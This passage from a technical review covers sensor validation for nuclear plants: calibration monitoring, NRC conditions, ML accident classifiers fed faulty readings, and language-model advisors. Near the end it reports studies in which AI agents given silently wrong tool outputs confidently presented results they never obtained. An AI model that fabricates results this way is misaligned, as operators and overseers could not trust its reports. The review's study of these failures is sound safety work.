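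This works because each sensor has a different set of neighbors. In the larger turbine model, three temperature signals had the same neighbors, so a fault in any of them produced the same pattern. The kernel-regression example has the same weakness because each signal helps predict all the others. The program can't identify the failed sensor from the list of flagged ones, so it has to rely on the sizes of the residuals.

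One fault can also hide another. If the output and pressure sensors both fail, the pattern is the same as when only the output sensor fails. A sequel, *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013), represents this uncertainty by giving each sensor a probability of being faulty. The program also checks the most informative sensors first, so that it has a useful answer if time runs out.

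The sequel starts each sensor with a 50% chance of being faulty and assumes that a real fault disturbs each related check 99% of the time. Applying those numbers to the broken temperature wire gives these results:

- temperature: 99%
- fuel: 51%
- output and pressure: about 1.5% each

The fuel sensor's estimated chance of being faulty stays near 50% because the temperature fault would cause the same alarms whether or not the fuel sensor was working. If each sensor had started with a 1% chance of being faulty, the estimate for the fuel sensor would have stayed at about 1%.

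Ibargüengoytia and colleagues say their first method worked well for catastrophic failures, such as a cut wire, but would not be enough for slow loss of calibration. They also wanted another level of reasoning to recognize when the plant had failed and the sensor was reading correctly.

### Replacing scheduled calibrations

Nuclear plants had a financial reason to look for slow loss of calibration. Technicians traditionally calibrated safety-related instruments at every refueling outage, although few needed it. The NRC review puts the cost at $900 to $2,000 for each of 50 to 150 channels, or $45,000 to $300,000 per outage. Handling a working instrument can also damage it or leave it wrongly calibrated. The Tennessee researchers suggested in 1988 that their methods might reduce this work.

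Argonne National Laboratory developed Tennessee's early work into the multivariate state estimation technique, or MSET. Like kernel regression, MSET compares current readings with stored plant states and estimates every signal from a weighted combination of those states. It also accounts for how similar the stored states are to one another, so a group of nearly identical states doesn't dominate the estimate.

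Two American companies, SmartSignal and Expert Microsystems, licensed MSET for commercial software. In 2004 an intellectual property dispute led Expert Microsystems to replace MSET with another kernel method. Other groups used neural networks to learn the same kind of relation. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway, for example, developed such a system and used it to monitor nuclear plant sensors.

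In each case, software tests the residual with a fixed limit or a sequential test. Calibration monitoring rarely needs an immediate answer, so an engineer may analyze the data later on a separate computer. "On-line" means only that the data come from a running plant.

### The NRC's conditions

In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to let plants calibrate most safety-related instruments less often, at intervals of up to eight years, if on-line monitoring showed they were still accurate. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group at every refueling outage, taking them in turn. With four sensors and 18 months between outages, they would manually calibrate each sensor every six years.

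The rotation helps protect against shared drift because a technician can find the error at the next outage by checking one of the four sensors against an independent standard.

The NRC objected that a model's estimate was less accurate than the standards technicians used, and that nobody could trace its accuracy to those standards. Technicians would also inspect instruments less often and might miss other problems. EPRI replied that more frequent checks outweighed these disadvantages. This argument is strong for a sensor that starts to drift just after its calibration. Under the old schedule the fault could go unnoticed for 18 months, while a quarterly check could find it in three.

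The NRC's other objection was that monitoring usually covers a single operating point. A plant may run at full power for months, and the data from those months give little indication of how its instruments would read in an accident. For example, a pressure transmitter that has lost 5% of its sensitivity would still read correctly at 2,250 psi if it also had an offset of 112.5 psi. At 1,015 psi, the pressure at which the coolant boiled at Three Mile Island, it would read 1,077 psi. Monitoring only during normal operation would not reveal this error. EPRI studied past calibration records and proposed an extra allowance for such errors.

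In 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept but set 14 conditions for any plant that wanted longer intervals. They included the following:

- The plant must put a limit on the uncertainty of the estimates and show that the method's weaknesses have an insignificant effect on safety.
- It must normally exclude instruments that always operate near the top or bottom of their range.
- The software must distinguish a change in the plant from drift in an instrument, or the plant must use other controls to ensure this.
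- The plant must specify how large a deviation makes an instrument inoperable.
- The monitoring equipment must be adequately isolated from the safety instruments.

The last condition guards against a repeat of the short circuit at Crystal River.

The NRC did not endorse MSET or any other algorithm. Each plant had to apply for a license amendment and justify the method it had chosen.

### How uncertainty uses up the margin

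A plant's safety calculations already assume that its sensors may drift by a certain amount. A monitor has to raise an alarm before the drift exceeds that allowance, and its own estimate may be wrong. One formula in the NRC review, for errors that are independent of one another, sets the limit on the residual at

limit = √(*D*² + *T*² + *C*² − *M*² − *P*²)

where *D* is the allowance for drift, *T* the error of the test equipment, *C* the accuracy of calibration, *M* the uncertainty of the model, and *P* the allowance for monitoring at one operating point.

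Suppose *D* is 1%, *T* and *C* are 0.5% each, *M* is 0.6% and *P* is 0.25%. The limit is then 1.04%. If the model's uncertainty doubles to 1.2%, the quantity under the square root becomes slightly negative, so there is no usable limit. The monitor then cannot be used to justify a longer calibration interval, even if every sensor is in perfect condition.

Infrequent checks also reduce the limit. If a plant checks its sensors only every three months in an 18-month cycle, it must allow for drift between checks. The review's approach would reduce *D* to 15/18 of its full value, and the limit in the example would fall to 0.88%.

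The review gives the example of a sensor that drifts slowly over about six years. If the model is more uncertain, the plant has to schedule the calibration almost a year earlier.

Spillover complicates this because it reduces the faulty sensor's residual. In the kernel-regression example, about 31% of an error in the feedwater meter passes into its own estimate, so only 69% appears in the residual. If the limit is 1.04%, the meter must drift by 1.5% before the alarm sounds. The uncertainty figure therefore has to account for faulty inputs. A model that predicts healthy data very accurately can still be poor at detecting drift because its estimate follows the faulty reading too closely.

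The second volume of the review, which the NRC published in 2008, compares neural networks, kernel regression and MSET on simulated and actual plant data. It develops two ways to estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, one using formulas and the other repeated random trials. It treats this uncertainty as one of the most critical issues, because nobody can rely on the predictions to extend the time between calibrations without knowing it. A third volume tests the models on data that break some of their assumptions.

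The models assume that the training data are free of errors and cover the conditions in which the plant will operate. Both are difficult to guarantee. If a plant replaces a pump or changes its normal power level, the old recordings may no longer describe it. Engineers then have to retrain the model, after making sure that the new recordings don't contain a sensor fault.

### Which plants used the method

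By 2005 seven American plants were using on-line monitoring: Limerick, Salem, Sequoyah, Three Mile Island, V.C. Summer, Harris and Palo Verde. Sizewell B in Britain used a service from an American company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS). At Palo Verde the software had detected a failed hot-leg temperature sensor and also a fault in the plant itself, a seal failure in a main coolant pump.

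These American plants could use the software to look for problems, but they needed a license amendment to skip required calibrations. V.C. Summer planned to apply in 2005. A later review from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, found that no American plant had yet received an amendment. One reason was the cost of meeting the conditions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *AMS Corporation* (2018) reports that the industry considered a few of them too restrictive and expensive.

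AMS submitted its own method to the NRC in July 2020 and described it as an alternative to EPRI's. The NRC approved it in August 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2023). The approved document explains how owners of pressurized and boiling water reactors can apply for longer intervals between calibrations of pressure transmitters, which can also measure level and flow. AMS says its method statistically analyzes data stored in the plant computer and could help a typical large pressurized water reactor avoid about 100 calibrations per fuel cycle.

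In an undated count, AMS says the NRC has approved amendments for six reactor units and that plants have applied for 11 more. AMS sells the service and has an interest in making adoption look strong, but the amendments show that the method has moved beyond demonstrations. By 2026, American regulators had accepted a specific method for deciding when to calibrate certain transmitters. They had not given general approval to learned models, and permission to postpone a calibration does not allow a plant to replace readings during an accident.

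### When the plant leaves its recorded experience

Slow drift is a favorable case for a learned model. The plant stays close to conditions in the training data, the other signals are usually healthy, and engineers have weeks or months to investigate a suspicious residual. If they are unsure, a technician can calibrate the sensor at the next outage.

An accident removes most of these advantages. Suppose feedwater flow in the kernel-regression example really falls to 60% while power and steam flow are still at 90%. The meter is correct, but the model has stored only states in which the three signals are equal, so it estimates 81.9% for all three signals.

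| Signal | True value and reading | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 90 | 81.9 | +8.1 |
| Steam flow | 90 | 81.9 | +8.1 |
| Feedwater flow | 60 | 81.9 | −21.9 |

The feedwater meter has by far the largest residual, so a program that treats the discrepancy as a sensor fault will reject that meter's reading. If the program then displays its estimate instead, operators will see a feedwater flow of 82% while the steam generator is losing water. The model could not have estimated the true flow, because a weighted average of its stored states always lies between 80% and 100%.

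The program divides by the sum of the weights to form its average. That sum is 0.06 here, compared with 1.28 when the meter drifted to 96. A low sum means that the current readings resemble nothing in the model's memory, so the program can withhold its estimate and show the original reading marked as unconfirmed. It still can't tell whether the meter has failed or the plant is losing feedwater. Operators would need a second flow meter or the steam generator's water level to find out.

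## Machine-learning advisors given faulty readings

An accident classifier takes in many readings at once and identifies the accident, whereas the learned monitors in the previous section estimate what each reading should be. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, chains of simple calculations whose coefficients a computer adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. The examples come from simulators because real accidents are rare. Simulated sensors work unless someone deliberately corrupts them, so a classifier can score perfectly in tests without ever receiving a bad reading.

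### Finding the bad sensor after a shutdown

Calibration monitors rely on the plant running steadily, but a shutdown changes nearly every reading within seconds. In *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, Choi and Lee (2020) trained a network to find faulty sensors during these changes. The data came from a Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute simulator, with 21 readings per second for the first 15 minutes of each accident. The accidents were loss of coolant, a broken steam generator tube, a broken steam line and loss of feedwater.

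The network gives each of 13 sensors a consistency index, which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a reading that is more than 10% wrong. For errors of up to 10%, the index is the square of the reading's accuracy, so a reading that is 5% wrong scores about 0.90. During training, the correct index can be calculated because the simulator supplies the true value, but in a plant the network would have to infer the index from the readings alone.

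Choi and Lee froze some sensors at their last value and made others drift at two or five times the real rate of change. Every healthy sensor's index stayed above 0.7, and every faulty sensor's index fell below 0.3. With the alarm set at 0.7, detection took 116 seconds on average, and none of the 2,152 healthy cases was rejected.

Several choices made the test easier. Choi and Lee left out the faults whose error never exceeded 10%, and they chose the alarm limit after seeing the results of the same tests. They also smoothed oscillating signals with a wide filter. Such filters normally average readings from before and after each moment, but in a running plant the later readings are not yet available.

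Detection times also varied widely around the average. During a loss of coolant, the network took 11 seconds to detect a slow drift in the secondary radiation monitor, but 343 seconds to detect the same kind of drift in a cold-leg temperature.

### What one bad sensor does to a classifier

In their second study, *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* (2020), Choi and Lee measured how much a faulty sensor degrades the diagnosis. Their classifier used 41 readings from the same simulator to distinguish nine types of accident, including a leak through a stuck relief valve. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the right accident had the highest score continuously from 200 to 900 seconds. With healthy sensors, the classifier was correct in all 453 tests.

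Choi and Lee then corrupted one reading at a time, starting one second into the accident. The reading either dropped to zero or drifted up or down at two or ten times the real rate. Five faults in each of seven sensors gave 15,855 tests, and accuracy fell to 82.71%.

| Corrupted reading | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Secondary radiation | 60.0% |
| Containment pressure | 68.7% |
| Cold-leg temperature | 83.1% |
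| Steam generator level | 87.6% |
| Pressurizer pressure | 93.0% |
| Flow from steam generator to coolant pump | 93.2% |
| Reactor vessel water level | 93.5% |

Secondary radiation matters because it reveals a broken steam generator tube. But tube ruptures made up only 36 of the 453 test accidents (8%), so most of the failures behind the 40% failure rate must have been other accidents that the classifier misdiagnosed. Two of the five faults made the reading drift upward. A false rise in radiation looks like a tube rupture, so these two faults would account for a failure rate of about 40%.

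Choi and Lee tried two ways of handling missing readings. The first was a modified classifier that accepts a marker for a missing reading and gradually replaces the sensor's last good value with the sensor's average, which raised accuracy to 96.75%. The second was a program called Missforest, which used many decision trees to estimate the missing reading from the remaining ones and then passed the estimate to the original classifier. This restored accuracy to 100%, but each estimate took about nine seconds to compute.

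The 100% figure probably depends on the faulty sensor already being identified. The 3,171 repair tests equal 453 accidents times seven sensors, so the five types of fault were not tested separately. That makes sense if Choi and Lee deleted the faulty reading, because the type of fault would not matter. In practice, the detector would have to find the sensor first. If it took 343 seconds to detect a drifting cold-leg temperature, the classifier would still be using the false value more than two minutes after the 200-second deadline.

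Full recovery also means that the other readings already contained enough information to identify all nine accidents. Missforest's estimate lets the classifier run but adds no evidence. If a tenth type of accident occurred, Missforest would still fill the gap with a value typical of the nine.

More recent tests of this kind come mostly from other fields. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, a 2025 study of power-grid protection, reports that a network identifying the type of fault on a power line scored about 0.99 out of 1 even when it lost its current or voltage measurements. But the average error in locating the fault rose from 7.8% of the line's length to 13.4% without voltage and 20.6% without current. A nuclear advisor could similarly name a leak correctly but misjudge its size.

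### How a classifier stays confident

A classifier like Choi and Lee's ends with softmax, a calculation that turns the accident scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers depend only on the differences between the scores. Unless the designer adds a "none of these" category, the classifier divides all its confidence among the accidents on its list.

An invented example shows why an impossible combination of readings need not lower that confidence. Suppose two radiation monitors measure the same steam line, and each reads 0 in normal operation and 1 in a typical tube rupture. The classifier has learned to calculate

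score = 6 × (monitor 1 + monitor 2) − 6

and softmax converts this score into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)) that a tube has ruptured.

| Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Score | Probability of tube rupture | Difference between monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 99.9994% | 3 |

The last row is physically impossible if both monitors work, yet it produces the highest confidence. The classifier adds the readings instead of subtracting them as a parity check does. The two monitors always agreed in the training data, so their difference never helped distinguish one accident from another, and the classifier did not learn to use it.

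Real networks are more complicated. The internal values of Choi and Lee's classifier cannot grow without limit, so its confidence would level off, but this could happen close to 100%. The softmax calculation also does not test whether the readings are compatible.

### Bad sensor, new accident or uncertain model

A low-confidence diagnosis could mean that a sensor is faulty, that the accident is unlike any in the training data, or that the readings fit two known accidents equally well. These cases need different responses, and a single confidence figure does not distinguish between them.

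| Situation | Sensor faulty? | Accident new to the model? | Model uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak near the boundary between "medium" and "large" | No | No | Yes |
| Two accidents at once, when the model has seen each only separately | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A tube rupture while a pressure sensor reads zero | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| A leak plus a false rise in radiation that exactly imitates a tube rupture | Yes | No | No |

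The case in the first row occurred in Choi and Lee's tests. With healthy sensors, the classifier's output was unstable for leaks near the boundary between two size categories, although the classifier still gave the right answer.

A Bayesian neural network estimates the uncertainty of its predictions by using a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single set and measuring how much the answers vary. The variation shows how much uncertainty the training data left. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a survey, describes one such network that predicted plant behavior. But every set of coefficients is applied to the same readings, with no allowance for errors in them, so one bad radiation monitor can make all the answers indicate a tube rupture.

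Detecting unfamiliar accidents requires a comparison with the training data. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a network that predicts how an accident will develop much faster than a full physics simulation. In 1,100 test scenarios, its errors tended to be larger when the predicted accident was further from the training data. The researchers use that distance to decide which scenarios need the full simulation. This is good evidence that distance can indicate an unreliable prediction. However, a faulty sensor also moves the readings away from the training data, so distance alone cannot distinguish between the cases in the second and third rows of the table.

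Leaving out one reading at a time can help, as in the Tennessee hypercube. In the third row, the remaining readings look like an ordinary tube rupture once the program ignores the pressure sensor. In the second row, the readings will probably still look unfamiliar whichever one the program leaves out. The method fails when a new accident first affects just one reading, or when several sensors fail together.

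The network in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) monitors many reactor sensors and identifies the ones that triggered an alarm, without needing a list of possible faults. This helps an engineer know where to look, but it does not show whether a sensor is broken or is correctly measuring something unusual.

No analysis of the model or its training data would reveal the case in the fourth row, because the readings are familiar and the classifier is confident. Detecting it requires another measurement from the plant, such as a reading from a second radiation monitor or a water sample from the steam generator.

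### Validating first or training for faults

Engineers can put a validator in front of the classifier, or train the classifier on corrupted readings so that it depends less on any one sensor.

The best argument for a separate validator is that operators can see which sensor is bad and stop using it for other decisions too. Engineers can also test the validator without running the classifier. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) describes a learned validator with a separate network for each sensor. Each network is designed to respond only to faults in its own sensor, which should limit how much one faulty sensor affects the results for the others. The method can isolate several simultaneous faults, and its mathematical guarantees cover how the networks respond to faults. The researchers have demonstrated it only on a simulated vehicle, and they leave faults in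 the equipment itself to future work.

A validator takes time, as Choi and Lee's detector shows, and it can reject a good reading. Training the classifier to handle faults avoids both problems because the classifier does not have to label each sensor good or bad. It can also learn to use the remaining sensors better.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) measures this benefit in a detector with eight input channels. The researchers randomly removed channels during training, then measured the probability that the detector would score a real event above a non-event, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

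| Channels lost | Ordinary training | Training with missing channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.543 | 0.586 |

Training helped a lot when half the channels were missing and caused no measurable loss when all of them worked. It barely helped when only one channel was left, because training can only teach a model to use redundant information that is already there. The test also removed channels outright, and a model that has learned to work without a reading may still rely on one that is plausible but wrong.

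A less obvious risk of training on false values is that the classifier may learn to give a good instrument too little weight. Suppose radiation reads high in 95% of tube ruptures and 1% of other accidents, so that a high reading favors a rupture by 95 to 1. If a designer then gives 10% of all training examples a falsely high reading, high readings appear in 95.5% of ruptures and 10.9% of other accidents, and the ratio falls to about 9 to 1. That is far too low if real monitors fail that way only once in 1,000 accidents.

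A classifier that tolerates faulty readings may also hide the fault. If it gives the right diagnosis despite a broken pressure sensor, nobody may learn that the sensor is broken, even though the same sensor may also feed an automatic control.

Signal validation and training a classifier with missing inputs work well together, because the validator can mark doubtful readings and the classifier can use the marks. Choi and Lee's modified classifier accepts such marks, but its 96.75% accuracy still needs confirming with a validator that takes time to respond and sometimes marks the wrong sensor.

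Such a test should also include faults that the accident causes. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) compares four models for fusion experiments under six kinds of sensor failure. It notes that almost all published evaluations assume complete, clean data, although a sudden plasma collapse can degrade the sensors just before the model needs them. Fission plants have the same problem. At Crystal River the readings and the relief valve failed together, so a test that adds random sensor faults to an unrelated accident would miss the most dangerous combination.

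### PRO-AID and a language model

Language models, trained on large amounts of text, can answer an operator's questions in ordinary sentences. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory connected one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program based on physical laws (*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, 2024). Like the 1981 validation program, PRO-AID calculates residuals from relations such as the conservation of mass and energy. When a sensor is missing, it can calculate a substitute, called a virtual sensor, from other readings.

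The researchers tested the system on equipment that purifies liquid sodium. The equipment includes a heat exchanger with thermocouples at its inlets and outlets. About 500 seconds into the test, operators added 10°C to the reading from one thermocouple, TC 117. Roughly a minute later, five residuals had moved significantly away from zero.

| Residual | Thermocouples it uses |
|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 114, 116, 117, 119 |
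| R3 | 116, 117, 119 |
| R5 | 114, 116, 117 |
| R6 | 114, 117, 119 |

TC 117 is the only thermocouple common to all five residuals, but all five also use the same flow meter, so the table alone does not show which of the two is wrong. It is probably TC 117, because the missing residual, R4, was not disturbed. R3, R5 and R6 each replace one thermocouple with a virtual sensor, and by the same pattern R4 should replace TC 117. A bad flow meter would still have disturbed R4.

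PRO-AID can reach this diagnosis by fixed logic. GPT-4 received the state of each residual and a record of which sensors and faults could affect it, then reported the diagnosis in words. When the researchers asked why the other faults did not apply, GPT-4 replied that each would have triggered a different set of residuals. That is correct but would apply to almost any diagnosis. The answer didn't mention the flow meter or R4, so an operator who suspected the flow meter would have to ask again.

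For one type of question, GPT-4 assessed the data itself, using statistics calculated by other software. It correctly identified TC 117 as possibly faulty and TC 119, a healthy sensor, as operating normally. However, it had just described TC 119's readings as becoming less consistent, which does little to support the conclusion that the sensor was normal. Two correct answers are also too few to show how reliable GPT-4 is.

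In this system, PRO-AID tests the sensors with physics-based residuals, and GPT-4 mainly explains the result. This division is sensible because engineers can inspect the equations, but even a good explanation from GPT-4 is not a second check on the diagnosis. If an equation assumed the wrong flow path, PRO-AID could identify a working sensor as faulty, and GPT-4 could fluently explain the wrong diagnosis.

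In a later system, the language model does more of the checking. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that receives live readings and predictions from a physics simulation of the same equipment. The assistant correctly flagged negative flow rates and temperatures in the wrong order. A simple rule could also flag these readings, and a negative flow may be real if a failed valve lets water run backward. Detecting a 5% drift in a flow meter would be a harder and more useful test.

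Another approach uses a language model to build the diagnostic model from technical documents. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), such a system performed well on 60 diagnostic questions. Good answers show that the system can use its model, but the model can repeat mistakes in the documents. If a manual called the lamp at Three Mile Island a valve position indicator, the system would probably treat it as one.

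### When language models receive wrong values

The most direct recent tests of language models with wrong inputs come from outside the nuclear industry. These tests use agents, which are language models that call other software, such as a database or a calculator, and act on what it returns. A wrong value from that software resembles a wrong sensor reading.

*RITE* (2026) tests agents on shopping tasks in which tools return plausible but wrong values without an error message. These silent errors roughly halved task success for every model tested. They were also harder to handle than corresponding failures that the tool reported.

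*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with faulty tools. In 6% to 26% of runs, the agent confidently gave a specific result it had never obtained. The researchers traced these fabrications to the moment when the agent first accepted the bad data, before it retried anything or lost track of its task. A second language model that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual outputs reduced the problem.

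These percentages don't predict how an advisor would perform in a control room, where the readings obey physical laws and follow known patterns. But the difference between silent and open failures probably applies there too. A validator that labels a drifting pressure reading "invalid" turns a silent failure into an open one, and the agents in *RITE* handled open failures better.

Fixed rules can do the checking instead of a language model. In *OperAItor* (2026), language-model agents responded to faults in a simulated chemical plant. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked the agent's proposed actions, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a language model judged them. A larger model might judge better. The rules checked actions rather than readings, so they would not stop an agent from taking a permitted action for the wrong reason,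 such as reducing injection because of a misleading level reading.

As with accident classifiers, some researchers prefer to train the model itself. *PALADIN* (2025) argues that agents need explicit training in how to recover from tool failures, and it provides a library of more than 55 example failures for the agent to consult. This should help most when a tool returns an error or malformed data. If a reading is wrong but believable, the agent cannot recover until something reveals the error.

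Tests of machine-learning advisors given faulty readings should compare their answers with the true state of the plant. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language-model judges agreed only moderately when they classified an agent's behavior, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was 0.91 when they compared answers with the known truth.

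### Which inputs a parity check can test

A parity check needs a measurement model, enough independent readings, and an error bound for each reading. A language-model advisor may receive a mix of sensor readings, calculated values and written reports, which meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Input | Measurement model | Independence | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hot-leg temperature sensors | Known | Good, if they have separate power supplies | Usually available |
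| Feedwater flow calculated from steam flow | Valid while the level is steady | Good, if the steam flow meters are separate | Available, but wide |
| Margin to boiling | Known | None from the pressure and temperature used to calculate it | Depends on both |
| Operator's log entry | Depends on what the operator saw | Often poor | Rarely available |
| Maintenance note | Depends on the work and its date | Varies | Rarely available |

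Calculated values are easy to mistake for extra evidence. Suppose an advisor receives the coolant pressure, hot-leg temperature, boiling point and margin to boiling. Only the pressure and temperature are measured, and neither can be used to check the other. The computer calculates the boiling point from the pressure, and the margin from the boiling point and the temperature. The four values would therefore agree however wrong the pressure was, including in the earlier example, where a failed sensor made the displayed pressure 662 psi too high.

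Several written reports can repeat a single observation. Suppose three people report that a relief valve is closed, one in a log entry, one in a work order and one in a shift handover note, and each report alone favors a closed valve by 9 to 1. The combined evidence is 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, if they checked separately, but only 9 to 1 if they all relied on the same lamp. If that lamp shows only the command sent to the valve, as at Three Mile Island, the reports may provide no evidence that the valve is closed.

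An advisor can still check some written claims against physical readings. For example, it can compare a report that a valve is closed with the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe. These checks are useful, but they have no parity vector or guaranteed error limit. A maintenance note might be accurate, a day out of date, or about the wrong transmitter, and a tolerance such as plus or minus 2% can't describe those possibilities.

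The validator should work on the original sensor signals, before other software averages them, fills gaps or turns them into sentences. The advisor also needs a record of where each input came from, so that it doesn't count a sensor twice. Even with original signals, the conditions that validation depends on can fail during an accident. Boiling can invalidate the measurement model, heat can push an instrument beyond its normal error bound, and the loss of a power supply can mean that sensor failures are no longer independent.

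Deliberate falsification also removes the independence of sensor errors. Someone who can alter several signals can choose values that satisfy every physical relation, so agreement among the signals no longer makes an error unlikely. Extra readings help only if the attacker cannot alter them too. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) addresses this kind of attack and aims to identify simultaneous false data in reactor signals.

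### What regulators expect of input data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its most specific advice in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), which says developers should rigorously validate plant sensor data. When an AI system uses live readings to support decisions, the plant should monitor the sensors for drift or calibrate them periodically. The IAEA also recommends checking whether inputs fall outside the conditions in the training data. The report treats this check separately from data reliability, which matches the distinction between an unfamiliar accident and a bad sensor. It is a technical report, not a binding standard or a consensus of the IAEA's member states.

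Regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States have similarly made a joint call for careful validation and control of data throughout an AI system's life, according to ExecutiveGov's *Data Integrity Key to AI Systems in Nuclear Industry, Regulatory Agencies Say*.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, plant operators and developers together to examine a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Its summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, identifies confidence in the data as critical to any safety case. Participants also concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety consequences are high, and that plants still need several independent layers of protection. The PRO-AID demonstration supports this view because GPT-4's explanation depended entirely on equations and readings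 that it had not checked.

The detailed rules are still incomplete. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* says the project recommended a group to develop technical guidance, which might cover uncertainty standards and validation protocols. An uncertainty standard will be difficult to set. Participants in a British exercise with the Office for Nuclear Regulation thought it might be impossible to determine an AI system's overall uncertainty precisely, partly because its inputs are uncertain, according to Operations Engineer. In the United States, a review in NEI Magazine judged the NRC's existing guides for safety-related software adequate for AI but said they might need additions.

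The IAEA prefers data from real plants for final tests and says developers need a strong justification for relying on artificial data. This may be its hardest advice to follow, because there are few real recordings of severe accidents, so a classifier like Choi and Lee's has to depend mainly on simulations.

The IAEA also suggests running a new system alongside the existing one before anyone relies on it. A year of this could show how often an accident advisor's validator rejects good sensors during normal operation and routine shutdowns. It would probably show little about accidents, because the plant is unlikely to have one that year.
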